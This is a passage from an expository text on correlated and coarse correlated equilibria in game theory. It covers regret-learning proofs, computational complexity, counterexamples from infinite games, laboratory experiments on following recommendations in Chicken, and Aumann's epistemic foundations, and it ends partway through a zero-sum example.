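The first term is zero by the same cancellation as in the mediator's answer to a coarse bet, with the player's own regrets in place of the opponent's weights. The second term is at most m because each r(b) lies between −1 and 1. After T rounds the sum of squares is therefore at most mT, so no total regret exceeds √(mT) and no average regret exceeds √(m/T), however the other players behave. With three actions, every average regret is at most 0.01 after 30,000 rounds.

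Let every player use this rule. In each round, the players' mixed strategies form a product distribution. Let p_T be the average of these distributions over the first T rounds. When play is drawn from p_T, a player's expected gain from switching to a fixed action b equals their average regret for b, so p_T is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of √(m/T), where m is the largest number of actions any player has.

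These errors shrink to zero, but each p_T may be only an approximate equilibrium. The set of joint distributions of a finite game is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of p_T converges to a distribution p. Expected gains depend continuously on the distribution, so no player has a positive gain under p. Therefore p is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium.

For correlated equilibrium, each player keeps a separate regret for every swap of an action a for another action b, which is how much more they would have earned by playing b whenever they played a. They use the positive regrets as the weights of a Markov chain and play its stationary distribution. The first term in the bound vanishes for the same reason as in the mediator's answer to a bet on swaps, and the second is still at most m. Every average swap regret is therefore again at most √(m/T), and the same limiting argument gives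 an exact correlated equilibrium.

This does not prove Nash's theorem, because the averages need not be product distributions. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the players' shared history works as a coordination device, so we should not expect their actions to be independent in the long-run record.

### Learning with random actions

When players draw actions at random and observe only what the others played, the record of play is the share of rounds in which each action profile occurred. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this record approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all swap regrets vanish. It approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if and only if all regrets about fixed actions vanish.

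The regrets under the stationary rule still fall in proportion to 1/√T on average. No rule can guarantee a faster rate here, because chance alone produces errors of this size when the other players use fixed mixed strategies, as in an opinion poll.

Hart and Mas-Colell's main result is about a simpler rule that does not require players to calculate a stationary distribution. A player usually repeats their last action, but switches to another with probability proportional to their regret for not having made that switch every time in the past. If all players follow this rule, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

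Suppose two players want to choose the same one of two actions but start with different ones. If both always switched when they had positive regret, they would swap actions at the same time and never match. Because each player tends to repeat their previous action, eventually one switches while the other doesn't, and they match.

The record approaches the set but need not converge to a point in it. If it stayed inside the set from some round on, all regrets would be zero, nobody would switch again, and the record would converge to a pure Nash equilibrium. Otherwise it must keep leaving the set, by smaller and smaller distances.

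Hart and Mas-Colell got the idea for this research from the duality proof. Fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player best responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions, converges in every two-player zero-sum game. It would therefore find a correlated equilibrium if the mediator and the opponent in the proof used it. But the mediator chooses actions for everyone at once, and Hart and Mas-Colell wanted a rule that each player could follow alone.

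### How hard each equilibrium is to compute

If a game is small enough to write out in full, one can find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For two players with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 unknown probabilities, with 19,800 incentive inequalities for correlated equilibrium and 200 for coarse correlated equilibrium. The analyst can choose what to maximise, such as the players' total payoff.

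With many players, the program becomes too large to write down. A game with ten players and ten actions each has ten billion action profiles, but a bet needs only 900 weights for correlated equilibrium, or 100 for the coarse version. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden used this difference in an algorithm called "ellipsoid against hope". It searches for a bet that wins against every joint distribution, even though the existence proof shows that no such bet exists.

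The algorithm keeps a region that would have to contain any winning bet and tests the bet at its centre. The mediator's answer to that bet rules out part of the region, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. After enough steps, the region is too small to contain a winning bet. Some mixture of the mediator's answers then blocks every bet, and a small linear program finds that mixture. In *Correlated Equilibria*, von Stengel states the condition for this to run in polynomial time: the numbers of players and actions must be moderate, and expected payoffs must be easy to compute when players randomise independently. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

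Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown later replaced each of the mediator's random answers with a single action profile that does at least as well against the bet. The resulting equilibrium puts positive probability on relatively few profiles. These methods find one correlated equilibrium but don't let the analyst choose the best one.

Learning is simpler, but it is slow if one needs high precision, for example to reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.000001. Farina compares three rates of convergence.

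| How the error ε depends on the work | Factor by which the work grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning: ε proportional to 1/√T | 100,000,000 |
| Fastest learning rules he covers: ε proportional to 1/T | 10,000 |
| Ellipsoid method: steps proportional to log(1/ε) | 3 |

The ellipsoid steps are more complicated, so learning remains the most scalable approach when a rough answer is enough.

Nash equilibrium requires players to randomize independently, which makes the problem of finding one nonlinear. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because each player's optimal strategy solves a linear program. For general two-player games, Roughgarden presents evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm finds even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

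NP-completeness, the usual theory of hard problems, does not fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check once found. Researchers instead compare it with problems such as finding the end of a line in an enormous network where each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find an end. The line must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long, and no one knows a general shortcut.

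Stein and his co-authors knew of only three essentially different proofs that Nash equilibria exist. One uses a fixed-point theorem, another follows a path of strategies to an equilibrium, and the third uses topology to show that the map from equilibria to games covers every game. The second and third are closely related to the first.

### When a game is infinite

All these arguments rely on the game being finite. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger number takes 1 from the other, while a tie pays nothing. This game has no Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

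Suppose a joint distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let e be player 1's expected payoff under p, so player 2's is −e. Player 2's number is finite, so for any small δ > 0 there is some N that it exceeds with probability less than δ. If player 1 always names N + 1, they win with probability greater than 1 − δ and get more than 1 − 2δ on average. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating from p, so e ≥ 1 − 2δ for every δ, and therefore e ≥ 1. The same argument for player 2 gives −e ≥ 1, which is a contradiction. The game therefore has no coarse correlated equilibrium, and hence no correlated or Nash equilibrium.

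Existence still fails if we allow approximate equilibria, because the players' possible gains add up to at least 2 − 4δ, so one of them can gain at least 1 − 2δ. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) uses this game to show that the conditions of the standard existence theorem for Nash equilibrium are tight.

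The duality proof fails here because the order of moves now matters, so the minimax theorem no longer holds. If the opponent bets first, the mediator can still respond by making each number's probability proportional to the weight on it, so the opponent cannot guarantee more than zero. But if the mediator commits to p first, the opponent can choose a bet that wins an amount arbitrarily close to 1.

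Compactness fails too. If the players could name only numbers up to N, both naming N would be an equilibrium. As N grows, these equilibria do not converge to any distribution, because the numbers named grow without bound.

Both Nash and correlated equilibria exist even with infinitely many actions if there are finitely many players, each player's set of actions is closed and bounded (an interval, for example), and payoffs are continuous. Stein outlines the usual proof, which approximates the game by finite games, finds an equilibrium in each, and takes a limit. The last step is easy for Nash equilibrium but takes a delicate argument for correlated equilibrium, because recommendations that are almost identical can carry quite different information. *Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies* extends the regret approach to such games when the sets of actions are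 also convex.

### Games with a correlated equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium

Hart and Schmeidler extended their existence result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium. In *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, Rachmilevitch (2013) constructs a game with infinitely many players and no Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and choosing 0 always gives a payoff of 0. For player 1, choosing 1 gives −1 if all the others choose 1, and 1 otherwise. For every later player, choosing 1 gives 1 if all earlier players choose 1, and −1 otherwise.

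Suppose there were a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 chose 1 for certain, player 2 would copy them, then player 3 would, and so on, and player 1 would prefer 0. If player 1 chose 0 for certain, everyone else would choose 0 and player 1 would prefer 1. Player 1 must therefore mix, which requires all the other players to choose 1 with probability 1/2.

At least one later player must then choose 1 with probability less than one. The first such player must still sometimes choose 1, or the later players could never all do so. This player is therefore indifferent between 0 and 1, so the probability that the earlier players all choose 1 is 1/2. For the next player that probability is below 1/2, so the next player always chooses 0. The probability that everyone after player 1 chooses 1 is then zero, which is a contradiction.

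Two fair coins are enough to construct a correlated equilibrium. One determines player 1's recommendation, and the other determines a common recommendation for everybody else. Player 1 assigns probability 1/2 to all the others choosing 1, and is indifferent. Player 2 is also indifferent, because player 1 chooses 1 with probability 1/2. A later player who hears 1 knows that players 2 onwards have all heard 1 and so, like player 2, is uncertain only about player 1, who chooses 1 with probability 1/2. A later player who hears 0 knows that player 2 also heard 0, and strictly prefers to obey. The common coin stops the probability from falling from one player to the next, which it does when the players randomise independently.

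Rachmilevitch's game does have approximate Nash equilibria for any positive error. A game that Bezalel Peleg published in 1969 has none when the error is small. Each player again chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of 0, and choosing 1 gives a payoff of 1 if finitely many players choose 1 and −1 if infinitely many do.

No single player can affect whether finitely or infinitely many players choose 1. If the players randomise independently, Kolmogorov's zero-one law implies that the probability that only finitely many choose 1 is either zero or one. If it is one, everybody wants to choose 1, so infinitely many do, which is a contradiction. If it is zero, everybody wants to choose 0, so nobody chooses 1, which is also a contradiction.

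A mediator can make the chance 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, the mediator draws a random number N that is at least i with probability 1/i for each i, and recommends 1 only to players 1 to N, so there are finitely many 1s. If it lands tails, the mediator recommends 1 to each player i independently with probability 1/i. This produces infinitely many 1s with probability one, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

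Player i receives the recommendation 1 with probability 1/i whichever way the coin lands, and so learns nothing about the coin from it. Choosing 1 therefore has an expected payoff of zero, the same as choosing 0, so every player is willing to follow the recommendation.

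## What the signal must do, and whether people follow it

The mediator in a correlated equilibrium tells each player only their own recommendation and doesn't enforce it. But the players must know the distribution the mediator uses. A driver who is told "Swerve" can't judge the advice without knowing how often the other driver is told to swerve too.

### Public and private signals

A signal that everyone sees is easier to arrange than a private one. Battigalli (2025), in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, gives the example of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. They agree to go to the stadium if the sun shines and to the ballet if it doesn't. Each then has a reason to comply whatever the weather, because the other will be there.

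Public signals can produce only mixtures of Nash equilibria. Suppose everyone sees a signal s and the players choose their actions independently, using mixed strategies σ(s). Players know no more about the others' actions than they can infer from s, so player i expects the others to play σ₋ᵢ(s). If no player gains by deviating, σ(s) is a Nash equilibrium for every s with positive probability, and the overall distribution is a mixture of these equilibria.

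In Chicken, a public coin toss between the pure equilibria gives each driver 4.5 on average, and no public signal can give both more than 14/3. Private recommendations can give each driver 5.25, because the mediator can tell both to swerve without either learning that the other was told the same.

The mediator only has to keep a driver who hears "Swerve" uncertain about what the other will do. Under the three-cell distribution, that driver thinks the other will swerve with probability 1/2. The driver would still swerve if a hint raised this to 60%, but would go Straight if a hint raised it to 70%, which is above the threshold of 2/3. In the scheme that gives each driver 5.25, the probability is already 2/3, so any hint that the other will also swerve would make the driver go Straight.

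Private signals can raise the players' total payoff above what public signals achieve only if some outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium has a higher total than every Nash equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, the outcomes with the highest total payoff are Nash equilibria, so a public signal such as the weather can achieve the same total as a mediator who advises each player privately.

### What a coarse scheme needs

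A coarse correlated equilibrium requires enforcement but not privacy. Once all players have committed to follow the mediator, the mediator can announce the whole action profile publicly, because no player can change their action in response.

The mediator must hold players who sign to the agreement and keep the recommendation from those who refuse. In Moulin and Vial's game, for example, if the row player could hear "Bottom" and disobey it, their average payoff would rise from 4 to 14/3. The gain is the same whether the player refuses to sign but still hears the recommendation, or signs and then breaks the agreement.

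### Doing without a mediator

Aumann's original model requires only events that the players observe, not a mediator. Radio reports on a tournament between three evenly matched teams could replace his device with outputs A, B and C. The row player's station would report only whether team A had won, and the column player's station only whether team C had won. Hart and Mas-Colell argue that outside well-controlled environments it is hard to rule out that players have plenty of such signals. But the signals only work if the players also expect each other to act on them.

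Players can also try to replace the mediator by talking. If there are only two players, both hear everything said, so the conversation is a public signal. Each may also toss private coins, but given the conversation, one player's tosses are independent of the other's. Talk alone therefore gives two players only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

With three or more players, some can share information that others do not hear. Forges and Ray credit Imre Bárány (1992) and Elchanan Ben-Porath (1998) with showing that players can reach all correlated equilibrium outcomes by exchanging messages before the game. Bárány's result needs at least four players.

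Conversation can replace a mediator. Suppose, for example, that each driver in Chicken has a passenger, and the four people want to produce the three-cell distribution.

1. The passengers privately put the three cells in a random order and write the list down.
2. The drivers call out a number from 1 to 3 at the same moment. They add the two numbers, subtract 3 if the sum is more than 3, and use the result to select a cell from the list.
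3. Both passengers privately tell each driver that driver's action in the selected cell.

Neither driver can influence the selection, because the other's number is random. Neither knows which cell the two of them have selected, because they have not seen the list. If one passenger lies, the other contradicts them, and the group can check the list. This is easier than the general problem because the passengers have no actions in the game, so it doesn't matter that they know both recommendations.

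Two people can generate the signal without a third party if they have suitable objects, such as cards and envelopes. The drivers could write the three pairs of recommendations on cards, seal each card in an envelope marked with its driver's name, and clip the two envelopes of each pair together. After both have shuffled the pairs, they take one, and each opens only their own envelope.

Some evidence suggests that people correlate their actions when they can talk privately. In an experiment Moreno and Wooders published in 1998, three players could send private messages before each chose heads or tails. If all three choose the same side, the first two win 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise, the first two lose 1 each and the third wins 2. If everyone tosses their own coin, the first two lose 0.5 each on average. If the first two secretly agree on a side at random, they break even on average.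 Forges and Ray report that the results clearly rejected Nash play and supported a correlated equilibrium.

Past play can also serve as a signal, but a public one. If players cared only about the current round and predicted each other correctly, they would play a Nash equilibrium after every history, and the record of play would be a mixture of Nash equilibria. Players who follow regret rules don't try to predict the next round, so their record can approach correlated equilibria that no public signal could sustain.

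### Equilibria in which players ignore the signal

Players can always ignore a mediator and play a Nash equilibrium, because if the others ignore their recommendations, a player's own recommendation gives no information about what they will do. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) point out in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that Chicken has three such "babbling" equilibria, one for each of its Nash equilibria.

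This limits what a mediator can guarantee. A scheme weakly implements a distribution if at least one equilibrium produces it, and strongly implements it if every equilibrium does. A mediator who only gives advice can weakly implement any correlated equilibrium, but can't strongly implement one that isn't a Nash equilibrium of the game. Kar, Ray and Serrano studied strong implementation in *A difficulty in implementing correlated equilibrium distributions* (2010). They also characterised the correlated equilibrium of Chicken with the highest total payoff. In the version used here, that equilibrium gives each driver 5.25.

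The wording of the advice may help players coordinate on following it. In theory, a mediator who says "Ballet" and one who shows a symbol with no prior meaning can achieve the same outcomes. *Coordination via correlation*, by Duffy, Lai and Lim, compares the two in the Battle of the Sexes. According to Forges and Ray, significantly more subjects coordinated when the messages named actions, especially when they met a new partner in each round. A symbol can work only after both players have learned to read it the same way, and strangers have less chance to do this.

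### Private recommendations in Chicken

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to induce a correlated equilibrium that was better than any coin toss between Nash equilibria. In their version of Chicken, a driver who goes Straight alone gets 48 and the one who swerves gets 9. Each driver gets 39 if both swerve and 3 if they crash. The mediator recommended each pure equilibrium with probability 3/8 and mutual swerving with probability 1/4. Obedient players would average 31.1, compared with 28.5 from a fair coin toss between the pure equilibria. Duffy and Feltovich report that subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations.

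The choice of scheme made this a demanding test, because a little doubt about the other player is enough to justify disobedience. With the payoffs that Duffy and Feltovich reprint, a driver who hears "Swerve" and trusts the other to obey thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.4, and expects a payoff of 21 from either action. If the other driver obeys each recommendation only 80% of the time, this probability rises to 0.44 and going Straight has a slightly higher expected payoff.

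Cason and Sharma's other treatments support the same explanation. When subjects played against robots that always obeyed, the experimenters could implement the equilibrium. They could still do so when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern for other people's earnings does not explain the earlier disobedience.

Because the recommended equilibrium also paid well, the experiment could not distinguish between obeying because it was an equilibrium and obeying in the hope of a high payoff. Duffy and Feltovich designed theirs to separate the two. A driver who went Straight alone got 9 and the other got 3, while mutual swerving gave 7 each and a crash gave nothing. They compared four schemes:

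- The "good" scheme was the three-cell distribution.
- The "Nash" scheme chose each pure equilibrium with probability 1/2.
- The "bad" scheme chose each pure equilibrium with probability 2/5 and a crash with probability 1/5.
- The "very good" scheme chose mutual swerving with probability 4/5 and each pure equilibrium with probability 1/10.

Every scheme except the "very good" one is a correlated equilibrium. This includes the "bad" scheme, whose only defect is that it gives lower payoffs than Nash play, although Forges and Ray's survey describes it as not being an equilibrium.

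The experiment had 192 subjects, 48 for each scheme. They played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents and with neutral names for the actions. The experimenters announced the probabilities but did not suggest that following the recommendations would benefit the subjects.

| Scheme | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Went Straight after "Straight" | Went Straight after "Swerve" |
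|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 74% | 27% |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67% | 57% | 22% |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 37% |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 51% | 39% |

The share of recommendations followed can be misleading. Players who ignored the advice and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would still have matched between 48% and 58% of it by chance, depending on the scheme. The last two columns are more informative because they show how much the advice changed behaviour. Under the good scheme, hearing "Straight" rather than "Swerve" raised the frequency of going Straight by 47 percentage points. The difference was 34 points under the Nash scheme and only 11 or 12 under the others.

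The "very good" scheme had little effect, and subjects followed only 51% of its recommendations in its last five rounds. This suggests that they did not simply obey the experimenter or chase the highest payoff. They also made little use of the bad scheme, although it is an equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people generally follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the available Nash equilibria.

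The subjects' behaviour helps explain the difference. In this game, going Straight is better if the other driver swerves with probability above 60%, and swerving is better below that. The next table uses the observed rates of obedience to estimate how often a driver's opponent swerved after each recommendation.

| Scheme | Other swerves after you hear "Swerve" | Other swerves after you hear "Straight" |
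|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 73% |
| Nash | 43% | 78% |
| Bad | 52% | 59.5% |
| Very good | 59.5% | 61% |

Under the good and Nash schemes, obeying was clearly the best response to the other subjects' play, even though many of them disobeyed. Under the bad scheme, so many people disobeyed that subjects told to play "Straight" no longer had a reason to obey. Under the very good scheme, both actions paid almost the same after either recommendation.

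Average earnings were 5.44 with the good scheme and 5.65 with the Nash scheme, not significantly higher than the 5.39 in the rounds without recommendations. The statistical evidence is limited because each scheme had only four sessions. Even if all four showed a difference in the same direction, the one-sided test that Duffy and Feltovich used could not give a p-value below 1/16.

### Comparing public and private advice

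Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs that make public and private advice easier to compare. A driver who goes Straight alone gets 17 and the other gets 11. If both swerve, each gets 14, and if they crash, each gets 2. The private three-cell scheme and a coin toss between the pure equilibria then both pay each driver 14 on average, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both drivers. The mixed Nash equilibrium pays each driver 13.25.

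Each subject saw only their own recommendation but could work out the other player's, so the coin toss counts as public. Bone and colleagues ran 20 rounds with 48 subjects for each scheme.

| Scheme | Followed "Straight" | Followed "Swerve" | Followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coin toss | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| Private three-cell | 65% | 75% | 72% |

The overall difference between the schemes was not statistically significant, but the difference after "Swerve" was. Incentives may explain this. If the other driver obeys, disobeying "Swerve" lowers a driver's payoff by 9 under the public scheme and only 3 under the private one. Disobeying "Straight" lowers it by 3 under both, and subjects obeyed that signal at similar rates.

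Subjects in the private treatment followed "Swerve" more often than "Straight", though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The incentives don't explain this difference, since disobeying either recommendation lowers a subject's payoff by 3. Bone and colleagues suggest that Swerve looked safer, or that some subjects hoped for the equal outcome in which both swerve.

This experiment had no rounds without recommendations, so it can't show how much either scheme improved on unaided play. In the private treatment, subjects followed "Swerve" 75% of the time, which is also how often drivers swerve in the mixed Nash equilibrium. But the same subjects went Straight 65% of the time after hearing "Straight", so the advice did matter. The instructions also explained why a player does better by following the advice if the other player follows it, so the results are weaker evidence of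 whether people would work this out for themselves.

Forges and Ray describe a 2018 experiment by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal in which a public signal recommended one of two equilibria in games like the Battle of the Sexes. Subjects were less likely to follow the recommendations when the gap between the players' payoffs in each equilibrium was larger.

### Signing up in the laboratory

Georgalos and colleagues tested coarse correlation using Moulin and Vial's game with the 7s replaced by 5s. The only Nash equilibrium gives each player 3. Subjects could let a computer choose for them, and it picked one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. If both accepted, each got 10/3 on average. A player who refused chose an action without knowing whether the other had accepted.

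In the main treatment, both members of a pair accepted in only 31 of 480 cases, or 6.5%. The rate was 9.2% when partners stayed together for all 20 rounds and 4.6% when subjects played several similar games. After both players refused, they played the Nash equilibrium about 80% of the time.

Subjects did not generally dislike the gamble. When Georgalos and colleagues offered individuals a choice between a certain £3 and an equal chance of £2, £3 or £5, the subjects took the gamble 71% of the time. In another treatment, one person's choice determined the payoffs of both members of a pair, and subjects took the gamble 66% of the time. Neither risk aversion nor a dislike of unequal payoffs easily explains the low acceptance rate in the game.

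The difference is that accepting the scheme in the game is risky if the other player might refuse.

| | Other accepts | Other refuses and plays the Nash action |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| **Refuse and play the Nash action** | 8/3 | 3 |

Compared with refusing, accepting gains a player 2/3 if the other accepts and loses 4/3 if the other refuses. A player should accept only if they think the other will accept with probability at least 2/3. Row players accepted 25% of the time and column players 19%, so refusing was the better choice. Both players refusing is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, because the product of their losses from deviating is 16/9 there and 4/9 when both accept.

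This is evidence against one scheme, not against coarse correlation in general. The scheme's payoff was only 11% higher than that of an obvious, safe pure-strategy equilibrium. Moulin suggested testing a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed and gives each player a payoff of 5/3. A coarse scheme for that game gives one player 3 and the other 2, so both would gain much more by accepting.

The same study used the three-cell scheme to give non-binding recommendations. When the mediator recommended the Nash equilibrium, both players obeyed 89% of the time. When it recommended one of the other cells, one player could gain by disobeying, and the pair played the Nash equilibrium instead 67% of the time. This agrees with the theory, because the Nash equilibrium is this game's only correlated equilibrium.

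### Correlation without a device

In the rounds without recommendations, Duffy and Feltovich found almost no correlation between opponents' choices. The correlation was significant at the 10% level in only six of 64 five-round blocks, about as many as chance would produce. Subjects met a new opponent in each round and could not talk, so they had little basis for correlating their choices.

In *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) gave subjects more opportunity to learn from repeated play, but again without a mediator or communication. They used two games: Chicken and a game adapted from Moulin and Vial that resembles rock-paper-scissors.

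| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |
| **Middle** | 200, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 200 |
| **Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium of this game, both players use each action with probability 1/3, and each gets 100 on average. If a mediator chose one of the six off-diagonal cells with equal probability and both players obeyed, each would get 150 on average. A row player who heard "Top" would expect 150 from obeying, 50 from switching to Middle and 100 from switching to Bottom.

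According to the 2021 working-paper version of the study, subjects in some treatments saw bars showing what each alternative would have earned in place of their current action. In other treatments, the bars showed what each action had actually earned. Some subjects did not see their opponents' actions or payoffs. In the rock-paper-scissors game, subjects tended to avoid the zero cells in every treatment, and average play was close to the correlated equilibrium that pays 150.

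In Chicken, when subjects with little information saw the actual past earnings of each action, average play was closer to a correlated equilibrium than to any Nash equilibrium. When they instead saw what the alternatives would have earned, average play was closer to a pure Nash equilibrium. With more information, some pairs colluded by both swerving, which is not a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game.

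The experiment shows that a correlated record of play can emerge without a mediator, but not that people generally reach the best correlated equilibrium. Its results are averages over many rounds, and an average close to a correlated equilibrium doesn't imply that subjects had private signals or best responded in each round.

### People as mediators

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked subjects to design the recommendations for robot players, which followed a recommendation only when doing so maximised their expected payoff. A subject earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and earned more when the worse-off robot had a higher expected payoff. Each subject had five attempts at each of five games.

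| Game | Subjects who found the best scheme |
|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 79% |
| Matching Pennies | 73% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37% |
| Chicken, two versions | 18% and 30% |

Most subjects could use randomness and correlation when the fairest and most efficient outcome was an equilibrium, but had more difficulty when it was not. In the prisoner's dilemma, many kept recommending cooperation, although the robots would never follow that advice. In the two versions of Chicken, 93% and 96% of subjects found a scheme that the robots obeyed, but most missed the best one because they underestimated how often they could recommend that both drivers swerve.

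## What assumptions about rationality lead to each concept

The definitions specify which distributions are stable, but not why rational players would arrive at one. Several theorists have tried to derive the concepts from assumptions about what players know and believe. In these arguments, Nash equilibrium requires players to know each other's beliefs, while correlated equilibrium requires them to know that everyone is rational and to share a common prior. The closest counterpart for coarse correlated equilibrium is a set of axioms published in 2026.

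### Nash equilibrium and knowledge of beliefs

If rational players know what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best response to the others. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, start from this observation and ask what happens if players know each other's beliefs instead of each other's actions. They call a player's probability distribution over the others' actions a conjecture. A player's mixed strategy then describes what the others expect that player to do, so nobody has to randomise.

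If each of two players knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, consider any action of the row player to which the column player's conjecture gives positive probability. The column player knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the row player is rational, so this action must be a best response to the row player's conjecture. The same argument holds with the players exchanged, so the conjectures satisfy the indifference condition.

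The theorem describes the players' conjectures rather than the actions they take. If both drivers in Chicken think the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and both know this, their conjectures form the mixed equilibrium. But each driver is indifferent between the two actions, so both may go Straight and crash even though neither reasoned badly.

These conditions are weaker than common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Knowing what someone else thinks is still a strong requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and therefore what the salesman expects, but they don't want to make too much of this example. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can end up in a Nash equilibrium by accident.

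With three or more players, two of them may hold different conjectures about a third, and a player may think that the others' actions are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger's second theorem therefore adds a common prior and requires the conjectures to be common knowledge. This is enough because, when the prior is conditioned on the event that the conjectures are common knowledge, player i's conjecture is the same whichever action player i takes, so that action is independent of the others' actions. Since this holds for every player, the conditional distribution is a product distribution, and the theorem does not need to assume independence.

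One of their examples shows why the common prior matters. Two players play matching pennies, and a third bets on them. The bet pays 3 if the pennies match and nothing otherwise, while declining it pays 2. The third player thinks the pennies match with probability 3/4, but the other two put the probability at 1/2. All of this is common knowledge, and everyone agrees that each penny on its own is equally likely to show heads or tails. The third player bets, expecting 2.25. The bet would be worth only 1.5 if the pennies were independent and fair, so the agreed beliefs about individual players are not a Nash equilibrium. A common prior would rule out this disagreement. In another example, the players have a common prior and know each other's conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge, and Nash equilibrium again fails.

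### Correlated equilibrium and common knowledge of rationality

Aumann argued in 1987 that Nash equilibrium is hard to justify when players do not already know each other's strategies. Each player should play their part only if the other will, which to many people sounds like "a plain old circular argument". His alternative does not require players to know each other's actions or conjectures.

As in his earlier work, Aumann uses states of the world, information cells and a common prior π, but a state now describes everything that anyone is uncertain about, including the action σᵢ(ω) that each player i takes. Players know their own actions, so σᵢ is constant within each of player i's cells. Aumann assumes that at every state, each player's action maximises their expected payoff given their information. This is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality, because we can leave out any states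 that the players commonly know to be impossible. Aumann proves that the resulting distribution over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium.

For the proof, take any player i and any rule φ that replaces player i's actions with others. Within a cell P, the rule replaces one action by one other. Since player i's own action is optimal there,

Σ π(ω) [uᵢ(σ(ω)) − uᵢ(φ(σᵢ(ω)), σ₋ᵢ(ω))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states in P. Adding up these inequalities over all of player i's cells shows that φ does not raise player i's expected payoff. No rule does so for any player, which is the definition of correlated equilibrium. The common prior enters because the same π appears in every player's inequalities, so a single distribution satisfies them all.

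The converse also holds. If we treat the recommendations in any correlated equilibrium as the states, obeying them is rational at every state.

The algebra is almost the same as in the canonical representation, but this interpretation doesn't require a mediator, a device or any agreement. The state already includes the players' actions, but Aumann argues that they can still choose freely, because the model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what they will choose.

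The three-cell distribution in Chicken shows how this theorem differs from the one for Nash equilibrium. A driver who swerves thinks the other will swerve with probability 1/2, while a driver who goes straight is certain the other will swerve. Both drivers are rational and share a prior, but a driver who swerves doesn't know which of these conjectures the other holds.

Aumann's theorem describes the distribution over all the states but implies little about a single occasion. Brandl cites a later result by Aumann and Jacques Drèze on the payoff a player can reasonably expect given their information. The reasonable expectations are the player's expected payoffs after some recommendation in a correlated equilibrium of the game with an identical copy of each of that player's actions added. In Chicken, this allows any expected payoff from 2 to 7.

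### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann regards every element of the model except the common prior as following from the Bayesian approach itself. He defends the common prior by contrasting probabilities with tastes. Tastes are personal, but we criticise people for wishful thinking and ask experts for probability estimates. He argues that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He allows "information" to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. This makes the assumption easier to accept but harder to test, because any two people who disagree will differ in some of these respects.

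*A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* raises a more basic objection. The model may only record what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In that case, they never held the prior at an earlier stage, and it is unclear what it means for them to have shared it. If they did hold it at an earlier stage, they must have had beliefs then about their own future actions. The paper considers such beliefs problematic and calls this second interpretation distinctively non-Bayesian.

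Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, respond to this difficulty by characterising two local versions of the assumption. The assumption can also be interpreted through betting, without an earlier stage. In a finite model, the players' beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them from which everyone always expects to gain.

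Aumann uses the following zero-sum game to show what can happen without a common prior. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

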